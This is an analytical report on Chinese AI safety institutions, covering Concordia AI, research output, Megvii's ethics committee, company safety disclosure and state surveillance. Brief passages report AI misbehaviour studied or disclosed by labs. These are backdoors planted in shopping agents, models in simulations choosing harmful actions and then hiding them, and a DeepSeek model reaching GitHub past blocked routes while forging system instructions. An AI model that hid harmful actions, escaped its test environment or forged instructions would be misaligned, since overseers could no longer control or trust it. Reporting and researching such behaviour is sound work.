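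Concordia can choose its research questions more freely than a university centre, whose host appoints its director and reviews its work, but it still needs official goodwill. It holds its main forum and launched the new version of its platform at a conference that the central government supports, and it could not sit on national standards committees against the state's wishes. So its caution on political subjects is unsurprising and does not show that officials direct its research.

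A different problem is that Concordia has an interest in the foreign opinions it influences. In 2024, Ng told Carnegie Council that some influential people had presented AI as a contest in which China would do little to reduce the risks, and that Concordia's report examined whether this was true. The host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, who had never visited China, used Tse's evidence to question the American assumption that China was racing recklessly. Tse may well be right, but his organisation's work depends on people in both countries believing that cooperation is possible.

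Concordia also reports on activity that it helps to create. It counted 10 forums on AI safety and governance among the 133 at the 2023 World AI Conference, and 15 among the 107 in 2024, an increase from about 8% to 14%. One of the 2024 forums was its own. To save space, the same review concentrated on experts who were worried about frontier AI. It acknowledged that others disagreed, but a reader who missed that sentence could easily overestimate how common the worry was.

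Other English-language sources provide some check on Concordia's account. Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese documents directly, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes a testing scheme in which companies register their models and the industry ministry's think tank publishes the results. American and European research institutes also study Chinese policy, but they are not always separate from Concordia. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who has written some of the main outside assessments, contributed to the same international safety report as Ng.

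Concordia has published findings unfavourable to Chinese companies and institutions, which gives some reason to trust it. It published results in which American models were the most consistently safe and the biological risks of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. It also reported that there had been no news from Shanghai's new safety body since its launch, and that Chinese companies had not made clear how they would carry out their safety commitments.

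## What the centres changed in research, companies and state use of AI

Chinese researchers published about seven papers a month on the safety of frontier AI in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. The centres founded around 2019 did little of this work, although a few of their members later took leading roles in it. The centres also had little visible effect on companies. Most leading Chinese developers have signed safety pledges, but they publish safety results for very few of their models. Scholars at the centres criticised companies and schools for misusing AI but largely avoided discussing police use of it.

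### How Concordia AI counts safety papers

The figures come from Concordia AI's database of technical papers published since April 2023. According to Concordia's spring 2024 report, the database includes papers and preprints to which Chinese authors contributed substantially and which deal with large general-purpose models or AI for scientific research. It excludes studies of smaller models, even if they concern safety.

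Concordia's staff sort the papers into categories that include alignment, robustness, interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities. Another category, "systemic safety", covers wider problems, such as the misuse of AI in science and the detection of deepfakes.

Concordia identifies the groups behind the work by the last two or three names on each paper, where the senior researchers who guided it usually appear. It calls a research group "key" if at least one member is listed in that position on three or more papers.

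| Period | Average papers per month | Key groups |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | 13, under a lower bar |
| The next six months | Nearly 15 | 11 |
| 2024 as a whole | 18 | 24 by December |
| Mid-2026 | 50–60 | – |

The 2026 figure comes from *Nathan Goes to China*, the notes to an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Its host, Nathan Labenz, used Concordia's database. He describes a more than tenfold rise from "a couple of papers a month" in 2023, but the rise from Concordia's own average for that year is seven- or eightfold. He estimates that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month, a range too wide to show how far China is behind.

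The number of key groups more than doubled between May and December 2024, while monthly output held steady. Concordia AI suggested that more researchers were making frontier safety their main subject. Some of the increase may reflect the method, because researchers had seven more months to reach three papers. Most of the new groups were at universities, but the number of company laboratories on the list rose from two to five.

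Alignment was the largest research topic in spring 2024, and robustness was also common. For example, researchers from Peking University and the messaging service WeChat planted "backdoors", hidden triggers for bad behaviour, in AI agents that shop online. Researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing and the University of Science and Technology of China tested whether models would help people misuse chemistry. Tianjin University researchers wrote tests for "power-seeking", an AI system's tendency to gain more influence than its task requires.

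Interpretability was then a small field, but it grew later in 2024. In a study from early 2025, researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University found parts of image-and-text models that react to unsafe requests before the model answers. They used these parts to detect such requests and cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to under 5% (summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025).

### Where the research came from

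The key groups listed in Concordia's spring 2024 report were mostly university laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. They included two language-processing groups at Tsinghua, an alignment group at Peking University, a laboratory at Fudan, and teams at ByteDance and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The list did not include BAAI's ethics centre, I-AIIG, CISS, the Berggruen centre or Zeng Yi's group.

Concordia's counting method partly explains this. It leaves out philosophy and policy, the main work of several centres, and would also leave out the vat experiment by Zeng's group because the network was too small. That is a fair excuse for a centre of diplomats or philosophers, but a weaker one for BAAI's centre, which had *anquan* in its name from 2019.

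The Shanghai AI Laboratory now has the largest identifiable share. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* credits it with roughly one in ten papers in the database, a dedicated safety programme and a safety platform, Shu'an, released in 2026. The laboratory's earlier SALAD-Bench included more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological harm, malicious software and psychological manipulation. Like BAAI, the laboratory works on more than safety, and it also develops the InternLM models.

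Its director, Zhou Bowen, is the strongest link to the earlier institutions. In 2019 he represented JD.com on the national expert committee. He now chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards, which ChinaTalk considers arguably the most important AI safety body in China. At Tsinghua, Andrew Yao chairs I-AIIG's academic committee and leads two other institutes. Researchers from both institutes worked on a 2025 study of AI agents in imagined wars and pandemics. In 14,400 simulations with 12 models, many models chose harmful actions and then tried to hide them.

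People from the early institutions helped lead the later research, but these careers don't show that the institutions prepared them for it. Zhou was already a senior AI scientist when he joined the committee, and Yao had won the Turing Award long before I-AIIG existed. Concordia dates the sharp rise in interest to the two years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Large language models gave researchers something to test and made the dangers easier to imagine, which probably did more to raise interest than any set of principles.

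Foreign groups also influenced Chinese AI safety work. In July 2026 Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua's College of AI. Speakers said they wanted to match Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, two centres where safety researchers work together. In their slides, they credited earlier work by American and British groups, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

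The institutions with roots in 2019 have since begun to do more technical work. Beijing-AISI's comparison of 22 models and BAAI's FlagSafe platform both date from 2026, when the field was already large. Beijing-AISI also released a tool that year for checking the security of the popular AI agent OpenClaw, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

### Megvii's ethics committee

Megvii, which makes facial-recognition software, had some of the closest ties of any company to the early institutions. It backed BAAI and ran a joint laboratory with it, and Yin Qi of Megvii sat on the national committee. In 2019, when Megvii applied to sell shares in Hong Kong, it announced its own AI ethics committee. Biometric Update's *Megvii commits to guard against weaponization of facial recognition technology* reports that the committee would monitor problems, including threats to privacy, and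 send recommendations to management. MERICS adds that the committee was supposed to draw on internal investigations and a whistleblowing procedure.

Megvii's prospectus listed Emmanuel Lagarrigue, chief innovation officer of the French company Schneider Electric, as a member of the committee. Lagarrigue told the surveillance-industry publication IPVM that he had never joined. According to IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), Megvii approached him in mid-2019, and he declined later that year, before the committee had formed. Megvii may have named him while he was considering the offer, but it still told investors that it had a foreign supervisor when it did not.

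IPVM also found a confidential Huawei report, dated January 2018, on a test of Megvii's software with Huawei's video equipment. It listed a "Uyghur alert" among the software's basic functions and recorded that Megvii had passed. A separate entry recorded that the software could determine a person's ethnicity. Huawei said this was only a test and nobody had used the system in the real world. Megvii said it did not design its products to target ethnic groups, but would not discuss the document on the record. China's foreign ministry called IPVM's report slander.

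In 2019 Human Rights Watch withdrew another well-known but mistaken accusation against Megvii, that it had helped build a police app used in Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live. South China Morning Post's *AI unicorn Megvii not behind app* reports that the organisation found Megvii's code in the app was inoperable and had never been in active use.

The ethics committee did not exist in January 2018, so it was not responsible for the test. But it had a clear case to investigate once IPVM published the document. MERICS wrote in 2021 that it was still unclear what, if anything, the committee had changed. The committee was weak from the start because the company it advised could profit from police contracts and the committee had no evident power to stop a sale.

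### What companies disclosed after signing pledges

In December 2024, 17 companies made safety commitments that went further than Megvii's. They agreed to test models, fund safety teams and, in Concordia's summary, "enable external oversight". The industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on how they organised their safety teams and what data they used to test models. It wanted to collect good practices and had no power to punish companies that did not reply.

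Little of this information has reached the public. The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm looked for specific results for named models, such as how well a model resisted jailbreaks or protected privacy, and ignored general claims of safety training.

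| Safety information | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, a result available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

SemiAnalysis also found that none of the major developers had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyberattack, biological and loss-of-control risks. These figures make the companies look somewhat worse than they are, because more than half the period came before the 2024 commitments, and a developer that tests its main model may also release many small variants without separate results. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies. According to Labenz's notes, five of ten Chinese companies publish some safety evaluations, which can be true even if those evaluations cover a very small share of models.

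Companies may also have tested models privately. Chinese regulators examine public chatbots before release, so a developer can answer to the government without telling its users anything. Labenz suspects that officials and companies both see setting standards as the state's job, and that a company publishing its own risk rules would seem to be overstepping. This could explain why Chinese companies did not publish the risk frameworks they had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit, though it does not excuse them for breaking a commitment they had signed.

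The lack of disclosure extends to accidents. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policy. A 2025 rule requires organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Z.AI removed a public list of software flaws that its model had found and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

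DeepSeek has been more open, disclosing that one of its models reached the code-sharing site GitHub during testing after the developers had blocked other routes. The model also tried to forge system instructions and brought down internal systems. Colville found no evidence that a Chinese model had broken out of a properly secured test environment or caused an incident in someone else's systems.

State-backed testing provides another check. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that one large state-affiliated think tank found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. CAICT also planned to issue certificates after its own 2026 tests, ChinAI reported. Companies choose whether to register, so those with weak models can avoid the tests.

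The industry alliance that drafted the 2019 pledge on self-discipline also organised the 2024 commitments, and CnAISDA's members launched the revised version in 2025. The early institutions therefore helped turn general values into specific promises. Outsiders can now count how often companies publish a test, a check they could not make on a promise to be fair or responsible. Companies have published few tests so far.

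### Surveillance and ethnic profiling

The strongest criticism of Chinese AI ethics concerns the state's use of AI. MERICS argued in 2021 that real concern for ethics existed alongside the use of AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. In Xinjiang, where MERICS estimated that one million or more Muslims were in detention camps, AI supplemented ordinary police methods, though people still decided whom to label a terrorist. Elsewhere in China, several video-surveillance projects required software that could detect Uyghurs.

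MERICS linked Megvii, Yitu, SenseTime and CloudWalk to software for tracking minorities. It reported that Alibaba had developed facial recognition that could pick out Uyghurs, and that iFlytek had helped the police monitor conversations in minority languages. Alibaba belonged to the alliance that endorsed the Beijing AI Principles. CAICT led the separate alliance behind the 2019 pledge on self-discipline. In a 2018 white paper, CAICT had recommended that the authorities use AI to automate censorship and monitor public opinion.

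This looks like hypocrisy to a European reader, but MERICS explains that China's leaders see no contradiction because they put national security and social stability above individual privacy and rights. On this view, the state can protect most people from harmful AI and still use AI against a group it considers dangerous. The argument depends on letting the Party decide who is dangerous, with no independent way for those people to object.

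None of the centres' main publications examines police profiling. A 2020 paper on cross-cultural cooperation by Zeng Yi, Liu Zhe and Cambridge researchers comes closest, but it mentions the tracking of Uyghurs only as a cause of mistrust. The centres' scholars were more willing to criticise other uses of AI. Zeng objected to emotion recognition in classrooms and to software that hurries food couriers, and Duan Weiwen warned about companies that build profiles of their customers.

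Meanwhile, some university researchers were developing ways to recognise ethnicity. IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* describes the documents that one team sent to its publisher, Wiley. The consent form had no date or signature and did not mention that the research would be used to identify ethnic groups. Dalian Minzu University's approval letter was dated two months after the team submitted the study.

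The ethics reviews that China introduced in 2023 would catch some of these faults, because starting research without a required approval is now a violation. But ethnic profiling would still be harmful even with proper approval. To stop it, reviewers would have to object to the purpose of the research, which is much harder when the police want the results.

### Why scholars said so little

MERICS accepted that many of the scholars were sincere. It cited Xue Lan's warning that tension with the United States was discouraging exchanges about AI policy. A scholar may reasonably decide that work on medical AI or children's privacy will help more people than a protest that would end their career.

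Open criticism of the security services is also risky. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample questions, sold as a supplement to a national AI safety standard, that test whether a model recognises supposed threats to the state. In these questions, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and academic research or public art can count as extremism. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the 2024 safety commitments had contributed to the standards. Because criticism is risky, a centre's silence is poor evidence that its members approve of surveillance.

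A lack of independent funding makes dissent even harder. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, 77% of it from companies, compared with $557 billion in the United States. The Charity Law places charitable work under Party leadership. Foreign non-profits must register an office or work with an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee this system. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give $250–600 million a year to AI safety, much of it to groups that can pursue an unpopular question for years. Chinese researchers who want to do the same have few sources of support outside the state and its universities.

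These reasons explain the silence better than indifference does. They also mean that the centres cannot be counted as a check on the police. Their members could raise concerns privately, and some may have done so, but the public cannot judge whether private advice worked.

Ordinary citizens had more visible success, at least against companies. In 2018 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that Chinese people were willing to trade privacy for convenience, and users attacked him online. In a 2019 survey, more than 70% of respondents said they worried about privacy as facial recognition spread. A visitor to a Hangzhou wildlife park won a lawsuit over face scans, and other people then brought similar cases. Lawmakers tightened the rules on biometric data in the Civil Code, and several cities restricted facial recognition or considered doing so.

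Regulators responded even faster to deepfakes. In August 2019 an app called ZAO let users put their faces into film clips, and many were angry about what its owner might do with their images. Regulators ordered the company to make corrections, and soon afterwards a new rule required online services to label audio and video made with deep learning. According to MERICS, the ZAO case apparently prompted the rule.

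Citizens therefore changed some rules that the ethics principles had left vague, but the lawsuits and protests that MERICS describes mainly won protection from companies. The state kept nearly unrestricted power to collect personal data for policing, and someone the police had wrongly profiled could not rely on the precedent from the wildlife park lawsuit.

### Changes since 2021

The government now controls companies' use of AI much more closely. Besides the ethics review measures, it issued rules on AI companions in 2026 that ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under 14 (Concordia AI, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). These rules address real harms, and scholars such as Zeng had long called for stronger protection of children.

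Political control has also spread from surveillance cameras to language models through the generative AI standards that HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) discusses. A company that improves its *anquan* score may make its chatbot less likely to help criminals and also less likely to discuss human rights.

By contrast, scholars can now speak more freely about the dangers of future AI, even to the Party. On 30 September 2026 Zeng published an article in *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Central Party School, which educates officials. He argued that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until it is guaranteed to be controllable, and that people must stay involved whenever AI improves itself. He warned of an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl if the world kept putting competition before governance and used "information silos" to cover up problems.

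Zeng's advice conflicts with the plans of at least one leading Chinese company. Tang Jie of Z.AI has said that the company's goals are superintelligence and AI that improves itself.
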